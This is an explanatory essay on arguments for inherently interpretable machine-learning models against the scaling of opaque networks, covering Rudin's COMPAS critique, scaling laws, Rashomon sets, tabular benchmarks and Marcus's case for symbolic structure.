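# Arguments for Inherently Interpretable AI and How They Fared Against Scaling, 2018 to 2025

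## What was in dispute: readable models, hybrid systems and scale

An inherently interpretable model is a machine-learning model that its designers constrain, before or during training, so that people can follow how it reaches its output. From 2018 on, several groups of researchers argued that AI would need this property, or something close to it, before anyone could trust it to hold a conversation or to help decide who gets bail, a loan or an operation. Over the same years, most of the field built ever larger neural networks, whose behavior depends on millions or billions of numerical weights that training adjusts and that nobody can interpret by reading them. The two sides disagreed about how far these networks could improve, whether anyone should rely on them, and how much performance designers lose by making a model readable.

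### The vocabulary

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) called a model a *black box* if it is too complicated for any human to comprehend or if its owner keeps it secret. Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial program that the US justice system uses in bail and parole decisions to estimate the chance of a new arrest. COMPAS takes more than 130 inputs. Its formula might be quite simple, but COMPAS is still a black box because outsiders do not know the formula.

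Rudin compared COMPAS with an inherently interpretable model for the same task. An algorithm called CORELS had found the model by searching data for if-then patterns. The whole model is one rule that predicts an arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is 21 to 23 with two or three prior offenses, or has more than three priors, and predicts no arrest otherwise. Anyone can apply it by hand and object to specific parts, such as the use of sex as an input.

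A *post hoc explanation* is an account of a black box that a separate method produces after training. The news organization ProPublica made one for COMPAS, using a simple linear model with race among its inputs, and concluded that COMPAS itself depended on race. Rudin thought this inference was unsound because race correlates with age and criminal history in the data, so a stand-in model can reproduce COMPAS's scores while computing something else. An explanation is *faithful* when it matches what the model computes. Rudin held that no post hoc explanation can be completely faithful, since a perfect one would equal the original model, which would then be unnecessary.

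A *symbolic system* works on explicit symbols, rules or logical statements that people can read. SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd described in 1971, recorded the position and properties of each block in a small simulated world, updated the record as things changed, and drew inferences from it. A *hybrid system*, also called neurosymbolic, joins a neural network to a symbolic part. For example, a network might recognize the handwritten figures on a receipt and pass them to an ordinary program that adds them up. A person can check the program's addition line by line, but not the network's recognition of the figures.

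### Three proposed architectures

What a readable model looks like depends on the data. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, declined to give one definition for all domains and wrote down a general recipe instead. Given data points $z_1,\dots,z_n$ and a class $\mathcal F$ of candidate models, find

$$\min_{f\in\mathcal F}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\text{Loss}(f,z_i)+\lambda\cdot\text{Penalty}(f)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\text{Constraint}(f).$$

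The loss measures error, and the penalty measures how hard the model is to read, for example by counting the rules in a rule list. The constraint excludes some models altogether, and $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy the designer will give up for readability. This formulation allows a trade-off but doesn't imply that there must be one. If several models are about equally accurate and one of them is simple, the designer can choose the simple one and lose almost no accuracy.

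For tables of data, where each column means something by itself (age, number of past strokes), advocates of interpretable models proposed sparse rules and additive models. These include rule lists, like the one above, and scoring systems, which add up a few points and are small enough for a doctor to memorize. A generalized additive model gives each variable its own curve and sums the results, $f_1(\text{age})+f_2(\text{blood pressure})+\dots$, so a reader can inspect the curves one at a time. Some versions add terms for pairs of variables.

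Rules of that kind do not help with a photograph, because a pixel means nothing by itself. For images, sound and text, researchers proposed neural networks with readable parts. Some designs compare pieces of a new image with stored examples and base the prediction on the resemblance. A concept bottleneck network must base its prediction on a layer of named concepts, such as a bird's wing color or beak shape, whose values a person can inspect. The computation that produces those values stays opaque, so these networks are only partly readable. Rudin and colleagues generally preferred full interpretability where the data allowed it.

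In *The Next Decade in AI*, the psychologist Gary Marcus (2020) proposed the third architecture, which joins networks to explicit knowledge and reasoning. He proposed it because he thought that understanding language requires an internal model of the world that the system can update. He wanted explicit structure mainly because he expected it to work better. Readability was more of a side benefit, so his argument was rather different from Rudin's, even though both opposed the same trend.

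### The DARPA chart

DARPA, the US defense research agency, had officially stated the belief that Rudin was attacking. Its call for research proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), published on August 10 of that year, described an "inherent tension" between predictive accuracy and explainability. It presented the history of AI as a loss of explainability in exchange for better performance. Early systems reasoned over symbols and could print a trace of their steps as an explanation, but they were expensive to build and broke down on the complexities of the real world. The learning methods that succeeded them worked better but were harder to explain.

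A day later the program's manager, David Gunning (2016), showed prospective bidders a chart of that tension in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*. It plots accuracy on the vertical axis and explainability on the horizontal. Deep learning is at the accurate but unexplainable end, and decision trees, which reach an answer through a sequence of simple questions, are at the opposite end. The chart also includes more than a dozen other methods, among them random forests and Bayesian belief networks. The slide is labeled "notional", and Gunning and Aha used the same word for the chart when it appeared three years later in a magazine article, *DARPA’s Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*.

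DARPA thought the tension between explainability and performance could be reduced, and its program sought methods that were more explainable and still performed well. It named three strategies: altering deep networks so that they learn explainable features, learning structured models from the start, and inferring an approximate explanation from any black box. As an example of the second, DARPA cited a paper on rule lists that Rudin had co-written, and said in the call that such techniques were worth funding even if their performance was "less than optimal".

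Rudin reprinted a version of the chart, crediting it to the call, as an example of blind belief in a myth. She pointed out that the chart wasn't based on data and that its axes had no units. It was also unclear which algorithms would be used to produce it, and she questioned whether it would be fair to compare a decision-tree method from 1984 with a deep network from 2018. She also objected to the experiment the chart seems to depict, in which several algorithms are run once on a fixed dataset. In practice, analysts read the model, fix the faults they find in the data and train again, so a readable model can end up more accurate than the alternatives.

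DARPA conceded the complaint about data and units in its own label for the chart. The chart is therefore not evidence for a trade-off, though a sketch drawn without measurements could still turn out roughly right. The point about repeated cleaning is an empirical claim about how projects go, so it needs evidence from projects.

### "The Bitter Lesson" and the scaling laws

The case for scale rested on a historical argument before it had a formula. In his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (March 13, 2019), Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), drew on seventy years of AI research and the falling cost of computation. He argued that building in human knowledge looks like the way to get ahead during a single research project, when available computation is roughly constant. Over a somewhat longer period, computation grows enormously, and methods that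 can use it win.

He described a recurring pattern in which researchers build their knowledge into a system, it helps for a while, progress levels off, and a breakthrough comes from an opposing approach that scales up search or learning. In chess, the program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of the game. The same pattern played out in Go twenty years later. In a 1970s speech recognition competition, statistical methods beat systems that encoded knowledge of phonemes and the vocal tract. In computer vision, deep networks displaced hand-designed features.

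Sutton's essay does not mention interpretability. Of the three architectures, it applies most directly to hybrids, where people supply knowledge and structure. It applies less clearly to a rule list that an algorithm finds from data, because this is also a kind of search, with limits on the form of the answer. Sutton also allowed that human knowledge and computation need not conflict, though he thought they tend to in practice.

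The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton's essay within a week. His *A Better Lesson* linked the essay to a preference among newcomers to AI for massive computing power over specialized design. Marcus objected that Sutton's examples came from closed-ended problems such as games and object classification, while common sense is open-ended. The historical record could not settle that objection because it had no example of scale solving an open-ended problem.

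Ten months after the essay, a team mostly at OpenAI put numbers on the benefits of scale for language. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained networks of up to 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable weights) and measured the loss, which is the average error in predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word. The loss followed a power law in the number of parameters, the amount of data and the amount of computation, with some trends holding over more than seven orders of magnitude. The shape of the network hardly mattered. With the parameter count fixed, the ratio of width to depth could vary by a factor of 40 with only a slight effect. The usual form of the law for computation is

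$$L(C)=E+A\cdot C^{-\alpha},$$

where $C$ is the computation spent on training and $A$ and $\alpha$ are constants that researchers fit to the results. $E$ is a floor, the loss that would remain with unlimited computation, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, called the floor the irreducible loss and the remaining term the reducible loss.

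If $\alpha=0.05$, ten times the computation dependably cuts the reducible loss by about 11%, since $10^{-0.05}\approx 0.89$. Halving the reducible loss takes $2^{20}$ times the computation, or about a million times as much.

The value 0.05 comes from Kaplan and colleagues, who fitted their curve without a floor and so treated the entire loss as reducible. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, found that leaving out the floor can understate such exponents by more than a factor of two. They analysed later data and found exponents between 0.16 and 0.18 for the part of the loss above the floor. At those values, ten times the computation removes roughly a third of the reducible loss, and halving it takes about 50 to 75 times the computation.

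Those later data came from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained over 400 models and split the reducible loss into a term for parameters $N$ and a term for training tokens $D$:

$$L(N,D)=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that model size and data should grow in equal proportion, whereas Kaplan and colleagues had put most of any extra computation into size. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, using the same computation as an earlier model called Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher on a wide range of tasks. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) traced an error in the fit of Hoffmann's formula to an optimizer that stopped too early. The corrected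 fit raises the formula's minimum loss from 1.69 to 1.82 and supports the ratio that Chinchilla used, about 20 tokens per parameter. That ratio minimizes the loss only for a fixed training budget. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that developers also deliberately train small models on far more tokens per parameter to make them cheap to run.

The formula can be used to measure how much extra computation readability requires. Suppose a readable network follows the same curve as an opaque one but needs $m$ times the training computation to reach the same loss. Then $m$ is its *compute multiplier*, and with equal computation its reducible loss is $m^{\alpha}$ times as high. A constraint that raised the floor $E$ or lowered the exponent $\alpha$ would be much worse, because no fixed multiple of computation would close the gap.

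### Three claims

Arguments against opaque networks mixed together three claims that can be true or false independently.

The *capability claim* is that opaque networks will stop improving unless people build explicit structure into them. Marcus made a strong version of this claim, writing that without detailed internal models of the world, AI systems "will forever resemble GPT-2", OpenAI's 2019 language model. To test the claim, researchers would have to name tasks in advance and check whether networks still fail at them as the networks get larger. They would also have to decide what counts as explicit structure, which is hard once a network can use a calculator.

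The *trust claim* is that opaque systems, however capable, cannot be relied on where errors have serious consequences. Falling loss doesn't refute it, because loss is averaged over a great deal of text and can hide rare, serious mistakes. Marcus distrusted networks because they were unreliable, a complaint that better networks could in principle meet. Rudin worried that users cannot see what a model leaves out. COMPAS, for example, ignores the seriousness of the current crime, and she suspected that many judges do not know this. Rudin and colleagues exempted low-stakes uses and some cases where the model never errs or a human can verify the result, but not self-driving cars, even very reliable ones, because someone will need to know the reason for a crash. They also did not promise that people would trust readable models, since a user may inspect a model and decide against it. The relevant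 test is to have people work with both kinds of system, then measure which errors they catch and how much harm the missed ones cause.

The *performance claim* is that a model can be made readable with little or no loss of performance. Rudin made this claim for tabular data and, with more reservations, for images. Testing it requires comparing the best readable model with the best opaque one on the same problem, with equal effort put into both. The result may differ between kinds of data.

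Authors often held several of these claims. Rudin made the trust and cost claims but did not need the capability claim, and she granted that deep learning had brought major gains in computer vision. Marcus made the capability and trust claims. DARPA shared the worry about trust but doubted that a model could be made readable without losing accuracy. Sutton's essay contradicts only the capability claim, because he wrote about which methods perform best, not about trust. A larger network that answered Marcus's test questions correctly would count against his capability claim. It would bear on the trust claim only to the extent that serious errors had become rare. It would not bear on the cost claim until someone built a readable network to compare it with.

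## Whether simple models predict as well on tables of data

The claim that readable models lose little or no performance is strongest for tables of data. Rudin, writing mainly about structured data with meaningful features, called it a myth that accuracy and interpretability *necessarily* trade off. She wrote that once analysts have prepared such data, there is often no significant difference in performance between complex classifiers and much simpler ones. The complex classifiers she named were deep networks, random forests (which combine the votes of many decision trees) and boosted trees (which add trees one at a time, each correcting some of the remaining error). She compared these with rule lists and logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability. She added that tuning an algorithm's settings can change its accuracy more than switching to another algorithm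 does.

She acknowledged that good simple models can be hard to find. Restricting a model's form makes it computationally harder to find the best one, and someone who knows the field has to decide which restrictions make sense. Many organizations have no one trained to do this. She also allowed that some high-stakes application might need a complete black box, though she had not encountered such an application in her work on health care, criminal justice, energy and finance. Because her claim is about what happens "often", a single dataset cannot prove or refute it.

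### Why an accurate simple model might exist

Rudin argued that accurate simple models should exist in many fields because many different models usually fit a finite dataset about equally well. A large, varied collection of good models probably includes a simple one. The statistician Leo Breiman had called this abundance of good models the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which four characters give different accounts of the same crimes.

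Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, turned the idea into mathematics. Let $\hat L(f)$ be the average loss of a model $f$ on the training data, and let $\hat f$ be the model with the lowest such loss in a class $\mathcal F$. The *Rashomon set* for a tolerance $\theta$ is

$$R_\theta=\{f\in\mathcal F:\ \hat L(f)-\hat L(\hat f)\le\theta\}.$$

If the loss is the share of wrong answers and $\theta=0.01$, the set contains every model in the class within one percentage point of the best. The *Rashomon ratio* is the fraction of the class that belongs to the set,

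$$\frac{\mathcal V(R_\theta)}{\mathcal V(\mathcal F)},$$

where $\mathcal V$ measures volume. For a finite class whose models all have equal weight, $\mathcal V$ just counts them.

To argue that a good simple model exists, Semenova and colleagues put a simple class $\mathcal F_1$ inside a complex class $\mathcal F_2$. For example, $\mathcal F_2$ could contain all linear models and $\mathcal F_1$ only the scoring systems. Suppose that a fraction $r$ of $\mathcal F_2$ is good and that $\mathcal F_1$ consists of $k$ models drawn at random from $\mathcal F_2$. One draw misses the good models with probability $1-r$, so all $k$ draws miss with probability at most $(1-r)^k$. That is no more than $\varepsilon$ whenever

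$$r\ \ge\ 1-\varepsilon^{1/k}.$$

If 1% of 100,000 complex models are good, for instance, 526 random draws will all miss no more than about 0.5% of the time.

"Good" here means having low error on the whole population, which nobody can observe. An analyst can observe the training loss of the best simple model, $\hat L(\hat f_1)$. If $\mathcal F_1$ contains at least one good model, this number is close to the lowest true loss in the complex class, $L(f_2^*)$. With probability at least $1-\varepsilon$,

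$$-b\sqrt{\frac{\log(2k/\varepsilon)}{2n}}\ \le\ \hat L(\hat f_1)-L(f_2^*)\ \le\ \gamma+b\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\varepsilon)}{2n}},$$

where $b$ is the largest possible loss on one case, $k$ is again the number of simple models, $n$ is the number of cases and $\gamma$ is the tolerance. With 10,000 cases, 526 simple models and $\varepsilon=0.005$, the training error of the best simple model is at most 2.5 points below the complex optimum and at most $\gamma$ plus 1.6 points above it. The size of the complex class does not appear in the bound.

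The argument is weakest where it assumes a random draw, because scoring systems are not a random sample of linear models. Semenova and colleagues called the setup artificial but thought it might still approximate how simple models are spread among complex ones. They also gave a more realistic condition, in which the loss changes smoothly and every complex model has a simple one nearby. A Rashomon set wide enough to include a whole neighborhood must then contain a simple model. Whether short rule lists lie that close to boosted trees depends on the dataset.

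They suggested a quick, indirect check: run several standard algorithms on the same data. If all of them do about equally well without overfitting, the Rashomon set may be large, and a slow search for a readable model is more likely to succeed. The check depends on which algorithms the analyst tries. If they all miss the same pattern, their results will still be similar, and the analyst will learn of the pattern only when a better method becomes available.

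### The argument from noise

This did not explain why Rashomon ratios should be large for so many real tables. In *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) proposed that the cause is randomness in the outcomes. For example, whether someone commits a crime within two years of leaving prison depends partly on things that no table records in advance, such as whether the person finds a job. They argued that this noise leads analysts to make choices that result in simpler models.

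The argument starts with the variance of the loss. Suppose noise flips each yes-or-no label with probability $\rho$. A model that had error $e$ without the noise now has error $e'=e+\rho(1-2e)$, and the variance of its loss on a single case is $e'(1-e')$. If a model is wrong 10% of the time and noise flips 20% of the labels, its measured error rises to 26% and the variance rises from 0.09 to 0.19.

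Higher variance makes performance on the training data a worse guide to performance on new cases. For models in the true Rashomon set $R$ (those with nearly the lowest error on the whole population), with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$L(f)-\hat L(f)\ \le\ \frac{2}{3n}\log\frac{|R|}{\delta}+\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2}{n}\log\frac{|R|}{\delta}},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the largest variance of the loss among those models. With everything else fixed, the increase from 0.09 to 0.19 makes the square-root term about 46% larger.

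An analyst who tests models on held-out data will notice that they do worse there than on the training data, and will switch to a simpler class of models, for example by limiting the depth of decision trees. Semenova and colleagues simulated this by adding noise to four real datasets and choosing tree depth by cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on part of the data and tests on the rest. As the noise increased, cross-validation selected shallower trees.

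The simpler class then has a larger Rashomon ratio, meaning that good models make up a larger share of it. As trees get deeper, the number of poor trees grows exponentially faster than the number of good ones, so limiting the depth removes mostly poor trees. Semenova and colleagues found this pattern in 19 datasets and proved it for decision trees under some assumptions. The analyst may find an even simpler model among the good ones that remain.

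The argument explains well why added complexity helps little when a model has to learn everything from one noisy table. This situation is common, since other studies have reported that 8% to 38.5% of the labels in real datasets are noisy. But the argument applies less to a model that uses knowledge from elsewhere, because such a model does not have to learn all its complexity from the noisy labels.

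### Credit scores and COMPAS

In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a public contest, the Explainable Machine Learning Challenge. FICO told entrants to build a black box that predicted credit default and then explain it. Rudin and five colleagues entered a generalized additive model instead and won the contest's FICO Recognition Prize. She reported, without giving the scores, that interpretable models and explained black boxes performed equally well on the FICO data.

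How much "equally well" means depends on the size of the test. Suppose that a model is right on 73% of 1,000 test cases. The standard error of that figure is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.73\times 0.27}{1000}}\approx 0.014,$$

or 1.4 percentage points, so the true accuracy could easily be anywhere from 70% to 76%. Comparing two models on the same cases is somewhat more precise, because only the cases on which they disagree affect the difference. If they disagree on 100 of the 1,000, the standard error of the difference is about one point. A one-point lead then means that one model won 55 of the disagreements and the other 45, and a fair coin gives a split at least that uneven more than a third of the time. With 10,000 cases, the standard error of the 73% falls to 0.44 points, and a one-point lead starts to be informative.

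One contest, with its result reported by an entrant, is modest evidence for a general claim, but it is better evidence against the organizers' assumption. According to Rudin, they did not ask for an interpretable model because they had not expected that anyone could build one for the problem.

She compared COMPAS with a much simpler model, the three-rule list that CORELS found. On data from Broward County, Florida, the list and COMPAS had similar rates of true and false positives. The long COMPAS survey also leaves more room for mistakes. If people get 1% of its 130 or more entries wrong, and the mistakes are independent, about 73% of surveys will contain at least one mistake.

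CORELS minimizes the share of training errors plus a penalty for each rule. With a penalty of 0.01, it adds a rule only if the rule cuts the error by at least one percentage point. Older, greedy methods add rules one at a time and never check whether a different combination would be better, so they might use 200 conditions where five would do. CORELS rules out large groups of candidate lists mathematically, and it found the provably best list for the Broward data in under a minute. Finding the best list helps test whether simple models predict less accurately, because when a greedy method does badly, the cause could be either the model's simple form or the poor search.

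COMPAS is a weak benchmark, though. Experts designed it by hand, and Rudin noted that its documentation suggests people could understand it if its owner published it. A short rule list that matches COMPAS shows that the secrecy and the long survey did not make COMPAS more accurate, but it does not show that such a list can match the best machine learning. For more direct evidence that interpretability does not reduce accuracy, Rudin cited other studies of repeat offending, in which standard and interpretable machine-learning tools were about equally accurate across many definitions of reoffending and many types of crime.

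### Explainable boosting machines on larger benchmarks

Later researchers mostly tested a more flexible readable model, the *explainable boosting machine* (EBM). It is a generalized additive model whose curves come from boosted trees. The training procedure cycles through the variables, each time adding a very small tree that uses only one variable and corrects a little of the remaining error. After many rounds, the trees for a variable such as age add up to a single curve that an analyst can plot. The procedure can then add terms for selected pairs of variables. An EBM with dozens of curves takes far longer to read than three rules, but an analyst can still inspect every part of it.

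In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) compared readable models with one another on 216 real datasets. They tested nine methods on 137 regression problems, which ask for a number, and seven on 79 yes-or-no classification problems. Four methods were in both groups. In regression, EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, did best, and plain linear models were near the bottom. In classification, EBMs had a slight lead and naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic method, did poorly. The other methods' results overlapped too much to give a stable ranking, and properties of the datasets did not help predict which method would do best.

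The study included no boosted forests or deep networks, so it does not measure how much accuracy is lost by using a readable model. It does show that this loss will depend on which readable model an analyst picks, especially in regression. An algorithm that searches for provably optimal small trees produced much smaller trees than the usual method, and they predicted about as well, but training took roughly a hundred times as long.

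Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) compared the EBM with opaque models in *TabArena*. They examined 1,053 datasets from earlier benchmarks and removed duplicates, tables derived from images, artificial data and other unsuitable cases, which left 51 datasets with 500 to 250,000 training rows each. Rudin had complained that published comparisons create an illusion of progress because researchers tune their own method carefully and its rivals badly. TabArena largely avoids this problem because the EBM's developers supplied the range of settings to search, and Erickson's team tried up to 200 random configurations for each tunable method.

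TabArena ranks methods by Elo, a rating borrowed from chess that measures how often one method beats another. A 400-point lead means ten expected wins for each loss, and the scale fixes a random forest with default settings at 1000. Elo does not measure the size of the wins. For that, Erickson and colleagues also calculated how much lower the best method's error was on each dataset,

$$\frac{\text{error}-\text{best error}}{\text{error}}\times 100\%,$$

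and averaged the result over the datasets. An "ensembled" entry in the table below combines several copies of a method with different settings.

| Method in TabArena version 0.1 | Kind of model | Elo | Average error gap to the best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealMLP, tuned and ensembled | neural network | 1569 | 6.4% |
| LightGBM, tuned and ensembled | boosted trees | 1532 | 8.3% |
| CatBoost, tuned and ensembled | boosted trees | 1489 | 7.6% |
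| EBM, tuned and ensembled | additive model | 1292 | 14.4% |
| EBM, tuned | additive model | 1236 | 15.0% |
| EBM, default settings | additive model | 1202 | 16.0% |
| Random forest, default settings | many trees | 1000 | 21.0% |

The EBM ranked eleventh of 16 methods when each was judged by its best entry. Its rating implies that LightGBM would beat it about 80% of the time. The gap in error looks smaller. For yes-or-no problems, TabArena defines error as one minus the AUC, which is the chance that a model scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one. If an EBM has an AUC of 0.800 on a dataset where the average gap applies, the best method would have an AUC of about 0.829 and LightGBM about 0.813.

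The EBM therefore loses often, but it seems usually by a small amount. A model can be in the Rashomon set on nearly every dataset and still lose nearly every comparison, because the set includes models that perform almost as well as the best one, while Elo ignores how small a loss is. This largely reconciles Rudin's "no significant difference" with the rankings. A gap of one or two points is hard to detect on one table with 1,000 test cases but becomes visible in an average over 51 tables.

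### Models pretrained on other tables

When Rudin made her argument, the usual opaque model learned from the same table as the readable model it was compared with. Tabular foundation models are instead networks that developers train in advance on a huge number of tables, often artificial ones generated from random cause-and-effect structures. To use such a network on a new table, an analyst supplies the labeled rows and the rows to predict. The network returns predictions without changing its weights, so there is no formula specific to that table for anyone to inspect.

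In TabArena's 2025 results, these models did best on small datasets, and several could not handle the larger ones. By October 2026 they led the whole benchmark. *Thinking in Depth* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) rated 37 selected methods overall on the benchmark's 51 datasets. Google's TabFM scored 1883, Prior Labs' TabPFN-3 scored 1729, and LightGBM scored 1483. These ratings imply that TabFM, run with default settings, would beat a tuned and ensembled LightGBM about ten times for each loss.

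The electronics company Xiaomi (2026) reported the sizes of the gaps for the 13 regression datasets, where it tested its own foundation model against others. The average gap to the best method was 1.6% for TabFM and 2.4% for TabPFN-3. Tuned and ensembled boosted trees had gaps of 8% to 9%, so LightGBM's typical error was roughly 7% larger than TabFM's. A plain linear model had a gap of 40%, which means its error was about two thirds larger than the best method's.

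Neither Cai and colleagues nor Xiaomi included the EBM, so its performance against the newest models can only be inferred. It was 240 rating points behind LightGBM in 2025, and LightGBM was 400 points behind TabFM in 2026. Adding the two gaps suggests that the EBM would almost always lose to TabFM, though this estimate is crude because ratings from different pools of methods are not strictly comparable. The error gap allows a firmer inference, because adding methods to the benchmark can lower the best error on each dataset but cannot raise it. Unless someone has improved the EBM since 2025, its average gap on these 51 datasets is now at least 14.4%.

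### Inspecting the model and repairing the data

Rudin's objection to the DARPA chart also applies to these benchmarks. A test on a fixed table doesn't measure what analysts gain by reading a model and repairing the data. She thought this gain could exceed any difference between algorithms.

Her evidence was a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. The data included free-text trouble tickets, manhole inspections and accounting records for cables going back to the 1890s. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. By interpreting the results, the team found errors in the data and false assumptions about how it was produced, and correcting these improved performance significantly. The most accurate predictors they found were sparse models with meaningful features.

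TabArena cannot refute this, because Erickson and colleagues tested the methods on the datasets without modifying them. They acknowledged that feature engineering (building more useful columns from the existing data) could improve the predictions and change the ranking.

The New York project does not establish the reply either, because Rudin described no parallel team that cleaned the same records using boosted trees and tools for explaining them. Also, once a readable model has exposed a bad column, an analyst can fix it and train a black box on the corrected table. Both models then benefit from the repair, so the argument supports using readable models to diagnose data problems more than it supports using them as the final model.

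Some faults may be found without an interpretable model. Rudin described a neural network for X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable" in the images, which indicated the type of machine, not the patient's condition. She wrote that an interpretable model, or even a post hoc explanation, would have exposed the problem.

A proper test would give matched teams the same raw records and the same number of hours. One team would use EBMs, another boosted trees with explanation tools, and a third a pretrained model. The organizers would then score the final models on newly collected cases. None of the benchmarks above has this design, so the size of the advantage Rudin described remains unknown.

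### Where the cost claim holds for tables

The claim is best supported for noisy yes-or-no predictions about people, such as rearrest or loan default. The argument from noise applies most directly there, and the studies of repeat offending found little difference between methods. Even very simple models can be competitive in classification. On TabArena's 38 classification datasets, Cai and colleagues rated tuned and ensembled linear models at 1088, a little above a default random forest. An organization that replaced boosted trees with an EBM for a noisy prediction about people would probably lose a point or two of AUC, and might be unable to detect the loss in its own test data. That loss could cost a lender with millions of customers a significant amount of money, while a court might reasonably accept it to get a score that defendants can check.

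In regression, the claim that simple models predict as well holds only for the more flexible readable models, if at all. Linear models do much worse than complex models at regression in both the study by Billa and colleagues and the results from Xiaomi.

Pretrained models have weakened the claim for both kinds of problem by raising the accuracy that simple models must match. A Rashomon set depends on the best model in the class under consideration. If adding TabFM to the class reduces the lowest error, some simple models that used to be within a point of the best no longer are. Pretrained models also take less work than the strong black boxes of 2018, which often needed careful tuning, just as good readable models did. TabFM and TabPFN-3 reached their ratings with default settings, while an analyst who wants a readable model must still choose its form, prepare the features and run the search.

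## Whether understanding language requires symbols and explicit world models

Each column in a table already has a meaning, so a short rule can accomplish a lot. The meaning of a sentence, however, depends on how its words combine and on what the reader knows about the situation. Marcus argued that networks would never handle this reliably without symbols and an explicit model of the world. *Deep Learning* (Marcus, 2018) lists opacity among ten problems with deep networks, but Marcus thought its long-run importance was unclear, because a robust enough system might not need to be transparent.

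Marcus traced many of the other problems to networks doing well on cases that resemble their training examples and badly on cases that don't. Sixteen networks that answered questions about short passages averaged 75%, but their average fell to 36% when two researchers inserted distracting sentences into the passages. A network that had learned the Atari game Breakout failed when another team changed the height of the paddle. Marcus wanted to keep deep learning as "one tool among many" and thought that richer kinds of thinking also needed other tools.

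### Copying even numbers

In his simplest demonstration, from 1997, Marcus trained small networks to copy a binary number, $f(x)=x$, with one input unit and one output unit for each digit. All the training numbers were even, such as 0010, 1000 and 1010, so the last digit was always 0. The networks learned to copy these numbers and some even numbers outside the training set, such as 1110. But when given 1111, they typically output 1110. Adding hidden units or layers did not help.

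The cause is how training adjusts the weights. The weight from input unit $i$ to hidden unit $j$ changes in proportion to $\delta_j x_i$, where $x_i$ is the value of the input and $\delta_j$ is an error signal. If the last input is always 0, the weights leading out of it never change. The correct last output is also always 0, so training pushes that unit toward 0 whatever the other digits are. The network therefore learns to copy the first three digits and write 0 in the fourth place. Each digit has its own weights, so what the network learns about the third digit does not carry over to the fourth.

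A computer program avoids the problem by using a variable. The instruction "return $x$" works for 1111 as well as for 1010, even if no one has run it on an odd number before. In *The Next Decade in AI*, Marcus argued that operations over variables were the only known way to handle abstract knowledge reliably. He also thought people have something similar. In a 1999 experiment he ran with colleagues, seven-month-old infants who had heard patterns like "la ta ta" recognized the same pattern in new syllables.

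The copying experiment is weaker evidence than it seems. The rule "copy the first three digits and write 0" fits every training pair as well as "copy the number" does, so the network made no logical mistake. It did generalize differently from a person, which matters if people are going to rely on it. The failure also depends on how the network is wired. Marcus acknowledged that convolution, which applies the same weights everywhere in an image, solves a similar problem for objects that move around a picture. The transformer, the design behind GPT-2 and its successors, also applies the same weights at every position in a text, so the 1997 result could not show what a large language model would do.

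Marcus wrote test items for language models. In one, a speaker says "Yesterday I dropped my clothes off at the dry cleaners", has not collected them yet, and asks, "Where are my clothes?" GPT-2 answered "at my mom's house". Another item begins, "There are six frogs on a log. Two leave, but three join." GPT-2 answered that seventeen frogs were now on the log. Both answers were of the right kind, a place and a number, but were inconsistent with the facts in the prompt.

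Marcus took these failures as evidence that AI systems need an updatable internal model. He therefore predicted that systems without one "will forever resemble GPT-2", getting some things right but failing unpredictably when circumstances differ from the training data. He saw some value in larger datasets and better network designs, but thought "a more fundamental rethink is required".

The prediction does not specify whether designers must build in the internal model or training can produce it. Marcus noted that a network could in principle implement symbol manipulation itself. If ordinary training produced such a network, his sentence about GPT-2 would still be true, but he would have been wrong that more training on more data could not produce one.

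### Recombining known words

In *Generalization without Systematicity*, Lake and Baroni (2017) tested whether neural networks could recombine words they knew. Their benchmark, SCAN, pairs each of 20,910 commands in simplified English with one correct sequence of actions. The commands use a vocabulary of 13 words. For example, "jump left" means turn left and then jump, and "jump thrice" means jump three times. Lake and Baroni tried 180 configurations of recurrent networks, which were then the standard design for machine translation.

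When researchers held out a random fifth of the commands for testing, the best network got 99.8% of them right. They then trained the networks on commands that need up to 22 actions and tested them on commands that need 24 to 48. The best score fell to 20.8%, and rose only to 60.2% when the researchers supplied the correct length of each answer. In another test, the networks saw "walk", "run" and "look" in all kinds of commands during training, but "jump" only by itself. The best network got 1.2% of the longer "jump" commands right, although anyone who understands "jump" and "walk twice" also understands "jump twice".

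The same test with "turn left" gave a much higher score, about 90%. Commands such as "walk left" also contain the action of turning left, so the networks had seen how it combines with other actions. Adding 32 longer "jump" commands to the training data raised the "jump" score to 88.4%. The networks could learn to recombine words, but they needed many examples where a person would need one. Lake and Baroni thought the networks failed to extract general rules, such as "to do $x$ twice, do $x$ and then do $x$ again". They proposed adding structure to the networks or training them on many related tasks.

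A high score on SCAN, however, is only limited evidence that a network can combine words in general. Bastings, Baroni and colleagues (2018) found in *Jump to better conclusions* that SCAN does not always capture the kind of generalization it was designed for. They built a companion test that reverses the task, from actions to commands, and models that did well on SCAN did not necessarily do well on the reversed test.

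### A network joined to a program

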